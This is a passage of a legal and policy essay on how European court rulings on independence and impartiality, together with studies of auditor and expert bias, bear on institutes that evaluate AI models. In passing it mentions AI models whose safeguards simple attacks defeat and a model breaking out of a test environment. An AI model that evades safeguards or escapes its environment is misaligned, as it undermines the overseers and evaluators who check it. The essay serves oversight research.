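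The same Slovak law made ministries parties to some of the regulator's tariff proceedings, which the Court also allowed. Ministries could argue their view of the public interest, but the regulator had to remain free to reject it, and its decisions could not depend on their approval. The president also alleged that the regulator had cancelled decisions in 2017 under government pressure. The Court did not examine this because the Constitutional Court had sent it no information about the regulator's practice.

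Political appointment can still count against a body alongside other problems. In 2023, according to its digest of case law, the European Court of Justice refused a question from three Polish judges. Politicians had chosen, or themselves made up, 23 of the 25 members of the council that proposed the judges. The Court said that political selection of the council would not by itself have raised doubts. But the legislature had changed the council just as many Supreme Court posts were about to become vacant, and had weakened judicial review of its proposals. Poland's president had then appointed the judges even though a court had suspended the council's resolution.

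An official who stays too long can also be a problem. In April 2025, the EU Court ruled against letting Bulgaria's judicial inspectors stay in office after their terms had expired, which Bulgaria's Constitutional Court had authorised nearly three years before (BTA, 2025, *EU Court Holds that Post-Term Operation of Supreme Judicial Council's Inspectorate Infringes*). The danger is clear with an acting director, who may keep the job only for as long as the government puts off choosing a successor.

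### Officials who spoke out

András Baka, president of Hungary's Supreme Court, lost office in the same constitutional changes as Jóri. Baka had publicly criticised the reforms, and his six-year term should have run until 2015, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Judgement of the European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber)*. Cannoot (2016) points out in *Baka v. Hungary* that the reforms left no possibility of judicial review.

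In *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had denied Baka access to a court, which Article 6 of the Convention guarantees, and had violated his freedom of expression under Article 10. The International Commission of Jurists' account, *European Court : removal of Hungarian Supreme Court President unlawful*, stresses the court's ruling that Baka had a duty as well as a right to comment on reforms of the judiciary.

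Laura Codruța Kövesi, who led Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors, had criticised changes to anti-corruption law. In February 2018, the justice minister proposed her removal (Călin, 2020, *The Recent ECtHR Judgment Kövesi v. Romania*). Romania's judicial council advised against it, but the president signed the removal decree that July, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Laura Codruța Kövesi v. Romania*.

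Unlike Baka, Kövesi could have gone to a national court, but it would not have helped much. ECHRCaseLaw's *Prosecutors and judges have the right to criticize legal reforms* explains that the court could have examined only the formal aspects of the decree, not the claim that the real reason for it was Kövesi's criticism.

In *Case of Kövesi v. Romania* (2020) the Strasbourg court again found violations of both articles. It applied the Eskelinen test, under which a state may keep a public servant's employment dispute out of court only if its law expressly bars people in that post from suing and objective reasons in the state's interest justify the bar. Romania met neither condition, and a review of formalities was not an adequate substitute.

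These rights cover a wider range of people than the Luxembourg rules on regulators. They belong to the individual and need no statute on AI, so the head of the British or German institute could invoke them today. They protect the institute itself only indirectly. A state can satisfy Article 6 by giving the director a full hearing, and the director may still lose because national law allows removal at will. Article 10 protects more, but the court gave Baka's and Kövesi's statements a high degree of protection because they were speaking about the justice system from inside it. It might give less to a civil servant's remarks about a commercial AI model, although the safety of such models is clearly a matter of public interest.

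Judgments also tend to come too late to restore anyone to office. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Baka's favour after his original term would have ended, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Jóri's removal with less than six months of his term left. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich suggest that Spain could compensate its two dismissed regulators, but point out that this would not repair the breach of independence.

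Central bankers in the EU have a better remedy, because the statute of the European System of Central Banks lets a governor challenge removal directly before the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2019 the Court annulled Latvia's measure against its central bank governor because Latvia had not provided enough evidence of serious misconduct. *Relief from Office of the Governor of the National Central Bank*, a commentary on the case, calls the decision unprecedented.

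### Staff, premises and budget

In the Austrian judgment, the Court accepted that a data protection authority's budget could come under a ministry's heading. The EU's own data protection supervisor has a separate heading in the EU budget, according to the text of the judgment on Lexploria, a legal database, but the Court did not require member states to copy that arrangement.

Newer statutes require more. Under the telecoms directive, regulators must have separate annual budgets, which the state must publish. The electricity directive requires a separate annual allocation that the regulator can spend as it decides, though parliament may still approve the total. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, also requires separate, public annual budgets, though these may form part of the overall state budget. Authorities must also have the premises and infrastructure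 they need and must choose their own staff, who take direction only from the authority.

These newer statutes would require a budget line inside a ministry to be at least separate and public, and the electricity directive also requires the body to control the spending. For AI evaluation, that control may be the most important of these conditions. If a ministry has to approve each purchase of computing time, it can stop a particular test by not answering the request. Also, if the ministry's technicians run the institute's servers, officials may be able to see results before the testers have checked them.

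Pay can also be used as pressure. The Advocate General's opinion in *Banco de Santander* (2019) quotes the Court's view that adequate pay is as essential to judges' independence as protection from removal. That view comes from a Portuguese austerity case, which Seierstad describes in *The Obligation to Establish and Uphold Judicial Independence under Article 19(1) TEU*. Portugal had cut pay across the public sector, including judges' pay, and the Court accepted the cuts. A cut aimed at a single body after an unwelcome decision would be much more suspicious.

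However, none of the judgments discussed here struck down a cut to a body's budget. The directives require "adequate" resources, and a government can nearly always argue that a smaller sum is still adequate. A ministry that wanted to weaken its institute would probably face less legal risk if it halved the institute's computing budget than if it dismissed the director.

### A worked example: the director who was moved

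Suppose an AI institute is part of a ministry, and its director is a permanent civil servant with no fixed term. The ministry signs a partnership with an AI developer. A month later, the institute reports that simple attacks defeat the safeguards on the developer's new model. Nobody asks the director to change the report, but six weeks later the ministry moves the director to a post in transport policy, at the same grade and pay, citing "operational needs". Civil service law permits transfers on that ground, and no statute mentions the institute.

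Here is how the move would fare if each rule covered the institute.

| Rule | Broken? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on instructions | No | Nobody told the director what to find |
| Complete independence, 1995 data protection directive | Yes | There was no term to cut short, but the ministry could influence the director through the power to transfer |
| Telecoms directive | Yes | The director still met the conditions for the job |
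| Electricity directive | Yes | The director had no fixed term and had committed no misconduct |
| Standard for courts, *Banco de Santander* | Yes, even before the move | Only ordinary civil service rules protected the director |
| Access to a court, Article 6 | Depends | A tribunal would have to be able to examine the real reason for the move |
| Freedom of expression, Article 10 | Possibly | The director would have to link the move to the report |

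The Hungarian judgment is of limited help here because it obliges a state to respect a term of office that the state has set, and this director has no set term. The breach of the 1995 directive would instead follow from the reasoning in the Austrian case, where a superior's power over an official's career was itself enough for a breach. On that reasoning, the ministry would have been in breach from the day it appointed the director, however well it behaved afterwards.

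Motive matters in only some of the rows. Under the telecoms and electricity directives, the director would not have to prove that the report caused the move, because "operational needs" is not a permitted ground. Under Article 10, the cause of the move is central. The six-week interval would help the director, but the ministry might produce a staffing plan that predated the report. Under Article 6, a civil servant whom the ministry may lawfully move at any time might have no right to the post for a court to protect, whereas Baka and Kövesi lost fixed-term offices.

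These rules would have allowed the minister to choose the director personally and the ministry to fund the institute from its own budget, subject to the newer requirements for a separate line. If the director had held a five-year term, the ministry could also have waited for it to end and declined to renew it, even if everyone suspected that the report was the reason.

The four middle rows would not actually apply, because no statute extends those standards to the institute. A director in Britain or Germany would have the two Convention rights and national employment law, while a director in the United States would have only American removal law. An ordinary national statute could change the result without any European court. If a statute had given the director a fixed term, allowed removal only for incapacity or misconduct, and treated a transfer as a removal, the ministry would have had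 to show one of those grounds, and a national court could have suspended the move while it reviewed the ministry's case.

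## The appearance of impartiality, for judges, investigators and experts

A fixed term and a protected budget don't stop an evaluator from favouring a developer. The person who runs the tests may own shares in the developer, have close friends there or hope to work there. Courts treat such ties as a problem of impartiality. They can seldom prove what a judge was thinking, so they mostly ask whether an outsider would have good reason to doubt the judge's impartiality. The European Court of Human Rights developed its impartiality rules for tribunals and has applied looser versions to experts and investigators.

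### Two tests and four factors

Article 6 of the Convention entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. *Campbell and Fell v UK* (1984) is one of the leading cases on what that means. John Campbell, a prisoner, faced disciplinary charges of mutiny and violence against an officer. The prison's Board of Visitors, an unpaid panel that also oversaw the running of the prison, found against him and took away 570 days of remission, the time off his sentence he could otherwise have expected.

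Campbell argued that the Board was an arm of the government. The European Court of Human Rights considered how members were appointed, how long their terms were, what guarantees they had against outside pressure, and whether the Board appeared independent.

The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for prisons, appointed the Board's members for three years at most, and no rule protected them from removal. The court still accepted the Board as independent. It did not treat appointment by a minister as decisive, because ministers appoint many judges too. The terms were short because few people would take on such demanding unpaid work for longer. The court was satisfied that the Home Secretary would ask a member to resign only in the most exceptional circumstances. The minister also could not tell members how to decide a case.

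The appearance of independence was harder to establish, because prisoners often saw Board members with prison officials and thought of them as part of the management. The court gave this some weight, but it held that such an impression was probably unavoidable in a prison and was not enough unless it was reasonable. The court did not think it was, since Board members had as much contact with inmates as with officials. An AI evaluator that talks to a developer's engineers every week could argue that this contact is unavoidable, because it can't test an unreleased model without them. But it seldom has similar contact with the people a dangerous model might harm.

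Campbell won on other points, such as his lack of legal help, but the judgment was lenient on tenure. The Board's members had no formal protection from removal, whereas Spain's tax tribunal failed the EU Court of Justice's independence test in 2020 even though its members had at least the ordinary protection of civil servants.

The court examined the Board's impartiality separately, using two tests. The subjective test is whether a particular member was in fact biased. The court presumes that members were not until someone proves otherwise, and Campbell had no proof. The objective test is whether the way the body is organised gives legitimate grounds for doubt, regardless of its members' personal conduct. The Board passed that test too, because it had played no part in the case before the day of the hearing.

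The objective test matters more for AI evaluation because proof of personal bias would normally be an email or a confession, and a tester who stops looking for problems a little early leaves no such evidence.

### A subordinate on the panel

Later in 1984, the court decided *Sramek v Austria*. Mrs Sramek had bought a plot of land in the Tyrol, where a public authority had to approve the sale. The district authority approved it, but the Transactions Officer, who represented the Tyrolean government, appealed. The regional authority then refused approval, which made the sale void.

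The regional authority had seven members, including a judge, a lawyer and three of the Land government's civil servants. The European Court of Human Rights accepted their three-year terms and their appointment by the government, because the law forbade anyone to give them instructions. It objected to one civil servant, the rapporteur, whose superior at work, the Transactions Officer, represented one side in the case.

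Nothing suggested that the Transactions Officer had told the rapporteur what to do. The court still found a violation, by thirteen votes to two, because people in Mrs Sramek's position could legitimately doubt the independence of a member who was subordinate to the other party.

The rapporteur had one vote in seven, but the court called the position a key one. The rapporteur set out the results of the investigation, commented on them and proposed a conclusion. Those tasks are also much of an AI evaluator's work, though an evaluator has no vote. An institute would have a similar problem if the official who wrote up a model's tests reported to the official negotiating the government's purchase of that model.

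Mrs Sramek also claimed compensation for the loss of the land. The court refused it, because the evidence did not show that a differently composed authority would have approved the sale.

*Findlay v UK* (1997) is a more extreme case. Lance-Sergeant Findlay, a British soldier, pleaded guilty before a court martial and spent eight months in prison. One "convening officer" had decided on the charges, chosen the members of the court and appointed the prosecuting and defending officers. All the members were junior to the convening officer, and many were under that officer's command. The officer could also dissolve the court before or during the trial, and the court's decision had no effect until the officer confirmed it.

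The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. Neither the members' oath nor the presence of a legal adviser, who had no vote and whose advice was not public, fixed the problem. A developer's internal safety team would have much the same problem if the executive responsible for a launch chose the tests, picked the testers from their own staff and had to approve the report, even if the testers signed an ethics pledge.

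Britain was able to keep its courts martial by reforming them. According to the UK Parliament's *Findlay court martial*, a ministerial statement, the government had already prepared reforms that were due to start in April 1997. In 2003, a man whom the Royal Air Force had dismissed after a court martial argued that no such court could ever be independent. The Strasbourg judges disagreed and, according to a summary of *Cooper v The United Kingdom*, found enough separation between the various roles and the chain of command. Serving officers still sat on the court, so separating the roles had been enough. That is encouraging for an institute that can't leave its ministry, and perhaps for internal teams at developers, although developers have a commercial interest in their teams' findings that an army doesn't have in its courts' verdicts.

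In *Findlay*, Judge De Meyer agreed with the result but wrote that the court should never decide anything on the basis of appearances, and that it had been wrong to do so before. In his view, the convening officer's powers were enough to justify the result.

De Meyer's objection is weaker than it sounds, though he was right about *Findlay*. In *Sramek*, too, the tie between the rapporteur and the Transactions Officer was real, though its effect was unproven. When these judgments rely on appearances, there is usually a real connection whose influence nobody can measure. An evaluator's reporting line to a developer would therefore matter much more than the developer's logo on the evaluator's website.

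### The EU version

The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted this approach in *A.K. and Others* (C-585/18), decided in November 2019. Poland had lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges and given the resulting disputes to a new Disciplinary Chamber of the same court. Judges in another chamber asked the Court of Justice whether they had to hand the cases over. It answered that they first had to find out whether the new chamber was independent (*Press Release No 145/19*, 2019).

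The judgment, as published on Lexploria, divides independence into two aspects. The external aspect is freedom from orders, subordination and pressure. The internal aspect is an equal distance from the parties, with no interest in the outcome beyond applying the law. Because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights must protect people at least as well as Article 6 does, the Court also adopted the Strasbourg court's four factors and two tests. A party's own doubts are relevant, but only if they are objectively justified.

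The Court's own contribution was to insist on considering all the circumstances together, as it did again in 2023 with the three Polish judges. Each feature of the Polish arrangements might be harmless alone. The same politically chosen council was involved, and its earlier members had lost their posts before their terms ended. Only newly appointed judges could sit in the Disciplinary Chamber. The Court also listed the chamber's unusual autonomy within the Supreme Court among the grounds for suspicion. Autonomy from experienced colleagues doesn't help if politicians helped choose the judges who have it.

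The Court left the verdict to the Polish judges, who decided the next month that the Disciplinary Chamber was not an independent court.

Assessing the features together suits AI institutes, because their weaknesses are often individually small. A director from industry, testers on one-year contracts, a budget inside the ministry and a memorandum with a developer may each be defensible on its own. But the method gives little guidance in advance. Someone drafting an institute's statute can't tell from *A.K.* which combination would make the institute appear partial.

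### Experts who work for an interested party

Article 6 requires an independent tribunal but does not mention independent experts. The Strasbourg court instead assesses experts under equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other. An expert's bias, or a legitimate fear of it, breaches this principle only if it puts one side at such a disadvantage.

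In *Bönisch v Austria* (1985), a federal food institute reported that Bönisch's smoked meat contained too much benzopyrene, which can cause cancer, and its reports led to his prosecution. The trial court then appointed the institute's director, who had drawn up those reports, as its expert. The director could sit through the hearing and question the accused and the witnesses, while a specialist on Bönisch's side could appear only as an ordinary witness. Bönisch was fined, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the trial had been unfair. It thought his doubts about the director's neutrality were understandable, and considered the director more like a prosecution witness than a neutral expert.

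Six years later, in *Brandstetter v Austria*, a wine merchant made a similar complaint and lost. A federal institute had analysed the wine and concluded that it was adulterated, and the court appointed an expert from the same institute who had not written the original report. The Strasbourg judges held that working for the same institute as the author did not by itself justify fears of bias. They also reasoned that a stricter rule would often make it unacceptably hard for courts to get expert advice.

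By contrast, the Strasbourg court found a violation in *Sara Lind Eggertsdóttir v Iceland* (2007). A child had severe disabilities, which her family blamed on mistakes at the state's university hospital around the time of her birth. She won damages at first instance. Iceland's Supreme Court then asked the State Medico-Legal Board, an official panel of doctors, for an opinion. Several of the doctors involved worked for the hospital, so they were assessing their own employer and colleagues. The board found no fault, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on its opinion when it reversed the award.

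The court has since reduced these cases to three considerations, as in *Letinčić v Croatia* (2016): the nature of the expert's task, the expert's place in the opposing party's hierarchy, and the expert's role in the proceedings, especially how much weight the judges gave to the opinion. Being employed by the opposing party is therefore not decisive on its own. It matters most when the expert has to judge the employer's own conduct and the court has little other evidence.

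A shortage of experts excuses some connections but not others. The Austrian wine expert worked for a laboratory that had no money at stake in the wine, while the Icelandic doctors worked for the hospital accused of negligence. Specialists with no tie to the main hospital must be hard to find in a country as small as Iceland, but that did not make the board's opinion acceptable.

For AI, the *Brandstetter* situation arises when an institute's tester warns that a model is dangerous and a regulator asks another tester at the same institute to confirm the warning. That would normally be acceptable. If the regulator asked the first tester instead, and gave the developer no real opportunity to answer with its own evidence, the case would look more like *Bönisch*. A regulator that clears a model based on the developer's own test report is closest to the Icelandic case, because the report's authors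 work for the developer. The regulator could reduce the problem by having someone else repeat the important tests.

These rights belong to the parties to a court case, so when applied to AI they would protect developers more than the public. A developer could invoke them if a regulator had fined it because of an institute's tests, but someone at risk from a model that had passed too easily would usually have no proceedings in which to complain.

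### Investigators, and the work they do

Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, requires an effective investigation when police or soldiers kill someone. Like rail accident investigators, those who carry it out report what they find, and others decide what to do about it.

In *Jordan v UK* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that investigators must have no hierarchical or institutional connection to the people involved and must also be independent in practice. A police officer in Belfast had shot dead Pearse Jordan, an unarmed man, in 1992. Officers of the same force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary, investigated the shooting under the supervision of an outside complaints commission. The investigation did not meet this standard because the investigators and the officer who fired answered to the same chief constable. The commission's supervision did not make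 up for this, since police officers had in practice done all the investigating.

An investigator lacks hierarchical independence when they and the suspect have a common boss, and institutional independence when they belong to the same organisation, even in separate departments. An investigator can easily have both and still lack practical independence. In *Ergi v Turkey* (1998), which the judges cited in *Jordan*, a public prosecutor relied heavily on what the gendarmes involved in the incident had reported. An outside AI evaluator with no formal tie to a developer would have the same weakness if it drew its conclusions from logs and summaries that the developer had selected.

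The supervision in *Jordan* is also a reason to worry about leaving testing to developers under a public body's supervision, because a supervisor who sees only what the investigators collected cannot know what they left out.

The court relaxed its approach in *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v Turkey* (2015). Cihan Tunç, a conscript, died from a gunshot while on guard duty. A military prosecutor investigated and closed the case as an accident. The family challenged that decision before a military tribunal, which included a serving officer who was not a professional judge. In 2013 a chamber of the Strasbourg court found that the tribunal was not independent enough, but the Grand Chamber, the court's larger panel, reversed that ruling.

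Its reasoning is the most useful in this field for AI evaluators. Article 2 requires investigators to be sufficiently, not absolutely, independent of the people and structures whose responsibility is in question, and the court assesses this on the facts of each case. It considers independence together with the promptness and thoroughness of the investigation and the involvement of the family, because all of these help to find out what happened. If independence is in doubt, the court examines more strictly whether the investigation was effective. It found the Turkish investigation effective because the investigators had secured the evidence and pursued the possible explanations of the death.

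On this approach, good work can make up for a moderate lack of independence. It can't do so for a judge, and Mrs Sramek didn't have to show that the rapporteur had misreported anything. But *Tunç* helps only an evaluator whose work others can inspect. If an institute publishes a two-page summary and withholds its methods, the number of attempts and the failures, outsiders can't examine its work more strictly.

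### Two American review bodies inside the executive

Independence can also be an issue for a complaints body inside a government. Two American bodies of this kind came before the EU courts because EU law lets companies send personal data abroad under a Commission "adequacy decision" only if the destination protects the data to an essentially equivalent standard. Europeans therefore need somewhere to complain about American surveillance.

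Under a 2016 arrangement, complaints went to an ombudsperson, a senior US State Department official whom the Commission had described as independent of the intelligence services. In *Schrems II* (C-311/18, 2020), the Luxembourg court noted that the ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and had no particular protection against dismissal. It also saw no sign that the ombudsperson could make decisions that bound the intelligence services. The court struck down the adequacy decision. As in the German data protection case, independence from the supervised agencies was not enough for an official subordinate to a minister.

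The United States responded in 2022 with an executive order and a regulation by the Attorney General, which created the Data Protection Review Court. Despite its name, it is part of the executive branch. The Attorney General appoints its judges, who must not have worked for the executive in the previous two years. Its decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to annul the new adequacy decision. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, he argued that the review court was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

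Latombe lost the case in September 2025 (T-553/23). SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* reports that the General Court found that the review court had adequate safeguards and that its judges could lose their posts only for valid reasons. The General Court also noted that the Commission could amend or repeal its decision if American protections weakened, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*.

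So a body inside the executive can meet the standard, provided that its members have security of tenure and outsiders may not interfere with their decisions. The General Court asked whether the founding text contained sufficient safeguards, and did not require that text to be a statute. This may appeal to a government that cannot get an AI law through parliament.

A government can change its regulations more easily than it can change a statute. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that the General Court judged American law as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in July 2023. President Trump had since removed several members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a role in appointing the review court's judges, and left the board unable to function. Allioui adds that the higher court has previously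 considered the situation at the time of the legal challenge.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, two of which concern the review court. In one, Latombe disputes the General Court's view of the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges. In the other, he argues that the legal form of that court's founding text does matter, because the Charter requires a tribunal "established by law".

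The *Latombe* appeal was still pending in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). By then the US Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, upholding the president's removal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the EU-US data agreement. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, asked the European Commission to review the agreement. Duball quotes American and European Commission officials who saw no threat to the agreement. The European Commission's representative stressed that *Slaughter* mainly concerned the commercial side, not government access to data. The distinction is fair, but anyone who treats *Latombe* as a model for an AI institute should wait for the appeal.

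### How much of this applies to an AI evaluator?

Article 6 covers bodies that determine rights or criminal charges, and an evaluator's report that a model helped a tester write malicious code determines neither. There are also good reasons not to apply the standard for judges to evaluators voluntarily.

The best argument for holding judges to a stricter standard of apparent impartiality than AI evaluators is that others can check an evaluator's measurements. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests, a second team can send the same requests and count the refusals. Nobody can rerun a trial like this, and two honest judges may weigh the same evidence differently without either being wrong. The losing side has to rely mostly on the judge's neutrality, so it makes sense to demand more of the judge.

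A strict appearance test would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work. People who have built advanced models have much of the knowledge of how those models fail, but a reasonable observer might doubt anyone who left a developer last year or plans to return. The judges in *Brandstetter* saw the same danger for courts that need chemists. An institute staffed entirely by people with no connection to the industry might appear impartial but miss a flaw that a former insider would have found. In *Tunç*, the court treated independence as one means of getting at the truth, which also supports a lower standard.

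The case for the higher standard starts with the report's influence on the decision. In Iceland, the Supreme Court made the decision, but the medical board's opinion did much to determine it. A minister who reads that a model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon is in a similar position to the court. The minister can ask questions but can't replace the finding with a better one. If the minister allows the release because of that finding, the evaluator has in effect made the decision, without the public reasons or the appeal that would normally come with a judge's.

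Checking is also harder in practice. Before release, perhaps only one or two outside teams have access to the model, often under a deadline, and the most alarming tests are the least safe to publish.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different findings. If an evaluator reports that a model broke out of a test environment, the record of the incident is evidence even if the evaluator dislikes the developer. If the evaluator instead reports that it found no way to make the model break out, the strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly it tried, and readers can't see the attempts it never made. A finding of safety depends much more on trust in the evaluator than a finding of danger does, because readers can often judge a finding of danger from the record. The stricter test should therefore apply to reassuring findings that someone will act on without an independent check.

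The rule in *Sramek* applies almost unchanged to those findings. Nobody who designs the tests, runs them or writes up the results should be subordinate to a person at the developer or in the ministry who has a stake in the outcome. The internal aspect in *A.K.* also applies, since a tester who owns shares in the developer has an interest in the result, even if they work carefully.

The presumption that a judge is personally impartial transfers less well to AI evaluators. Judges usually take an oath, hold secure posts and give public reasons for their decisions. Evaluators may do none of these things, and research on paid experts is another reason for caution. Asking evaluators to declare their interests would be better than presuming they have none.

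Equality of arms needs some adjustment, because an evaluation has no opposing parties. A developer will often see a draft and can correct mistakes in it, which is useful, but only one interested side gets to comment. A second expert with no tie to the developer could read the same draft and look for reasons the result might be too favourable.

For most other findings, the standard for investigators in *Tunç* is probably enough. A tester on a short contract who used to work in the industry can reliably report how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, as long as others can inspect the methods and results. Requiring that tester to have a judge's security of tenure would be a large burden for very little added protection.

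## Who pays and picks the evaluator

An evaluator that no minister can instruct may still depend on the developer whose model it tests. The developer can hire it again, drop it after a critical report or exclude it from the next test. The European case law on regulators barely covers this, because the state paid the regulators in those cases. The Strasbourg rulings on experts are more relevant, but they concern people who worked for one side in a lawsuit, whereas an AI developer chooses among competing testers.

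Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of dependence in two experiments that randomly varied whom the evaluators worked for. One involved pollution auditors in India, and the other involved forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in the United States. The experiments measured how much the tie changed the results, whereas a court can say only that a tie gives grounds for doubt.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

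In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly audits of factories likely to pollute. Each factory chose and paid an outside firm to audit it. The safeguards were good on paper. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. A firm that filed false readings could lose its certificate.

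*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated the real cost for a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, at about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

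With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 plants that had to file these audits in two regions, and put about half of them under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

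To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, which measures how widely they spread. If a pollutant's standard deviation was 60, an auditor who reported 90 units where the engineers found 120 would score −0.5. The researchers averaged the water and air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

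Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the factory had not hired them, so the change does not seem to come from better firms taking the new work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems.

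About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among the plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions most. An honest report was riskiest for them because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

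Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With a higher fee but no repeat readings, auditors can still take bribes. Repeat readings do little to deter auditors if lenient ones still get more work from factories, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of testing. The researchers also have some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

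Under the old safeguards, auditors had to be certified, were rotated and could lose their certificates, yet they still filed false reports in 29% of cases.

### Experts who knew which side had hired them

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were wrong. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) studied a less deliberate kind of bias, which could affect even an honest AI evaluator.

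Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two standard tools for rating the risk that offenders pose. In return, the experts would come back a few weeks later to score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 took the training and 108 returned. A retired lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that they were working for the prosecution and half that they were working for the defence. There was no real case, and everyone received the same three main files and the same rate of pay. Only four of the 108 guessed that it was an experiment.

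The main tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 or more usually signals danger. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave average scores about three points higher on all three files than those who thought they were working for the defence. When Murrie and colleagues compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was smaller on the second tool, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. The largest effects were 0.85 standard deviations.

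Afterwards the researchers sent the participants their scores. Pacific Standard reports that participants tended to think other people, rather than themselves, were at risk of bias. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Asking evaluators whether a client influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

A German experiment found a subtler effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in the field a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. The groups' overall ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants on the defence side put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those on the victim's side did. Half the participants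 used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several rival explanations, but this made no significant difference. The sample was smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the ratings.

An AI evaluation could go wrong in the same way. Two evaluators might give a model the same overall risk rating, but one might begin its summary with the safeguards that held and the other with the safeguard that failed.

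### What neither experiment shows about AI

Neither experiment involved AI, and neither shows whether AI evaluation is biased or by how much. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors or countries.

In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring again with the same equipment a few days later. Nobody has an equally standard instrument for measuring whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, and the developer may have changed the model by the time a second team arrives. Random assignment was also easy in Gujarat because there were dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas frontier AI has a few developers and not many more specialist evaluators. Finally, the price of an audit in Gujarat suggested that auditors were skipping work, but there is no comparable sign that AI evaluators do so.

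The forensic experts each worked for one of two opposing sides, and a lawyer had just told them what their side thought. AI evaluators are not hired to help win a trial. But a court usually also hears the other side's expert, while a developer's chosen evaluator may be the only outsider to see the model.

The forensic experiment is the more troubling of the two for evaluators that work inside developers' offices. Both groups received the same pay, so the size of the fee can't explain the difference in scores. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would remove the financial pressure, but someone who has spent four months alongside a developer's staff might still come to share their views.

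A similar experiment with AI evaluators seems feasible. Researchers could plant known flaws in a model, tell some evaluators that the developer hired them and others that a public fund did, and compare how many flaws each group reported.

### What financial audit tried

Investors rely on financial auditors much as ministers rely on AI evaluators, and legislators have long tried to keep those auditors independent. But they have mostly avoided the step taken in the Gujarat experiment. A listed company in Europe or the United States still chooses and pays its auditor, as a manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed these auditors' incentives. The law instead limits what an auditor can gain by pleasing the client.

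The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 covers the auditors of "public-interest entities", such as listed companies and banks. It bans fees that depend on the result of the audit. It also bans the auditor from keeping the client's books, running its payroll, designing its financial controls, taking part in its management and providing many other services. The auditor may still sell the client other work, but once it has done so for three years, the fees for that work may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years.

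Another rule addresses an audit firm's dependence on one client. If a client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, which oversees the audit for the company. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work before the report comes out. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm may continue for up to two more years. In every audit, an auditor who took no part in the work must check the draft report, and the final report must state who appointed the auditor and how long that auditor has served.

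The regulation also limits how long a firm can audit the same client. *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), by CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, explains that this limit is meant to counter what the EU calls the "familiarity threat". The basic limit is ten years for the whole firm, according to Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*, though extensions are possible.

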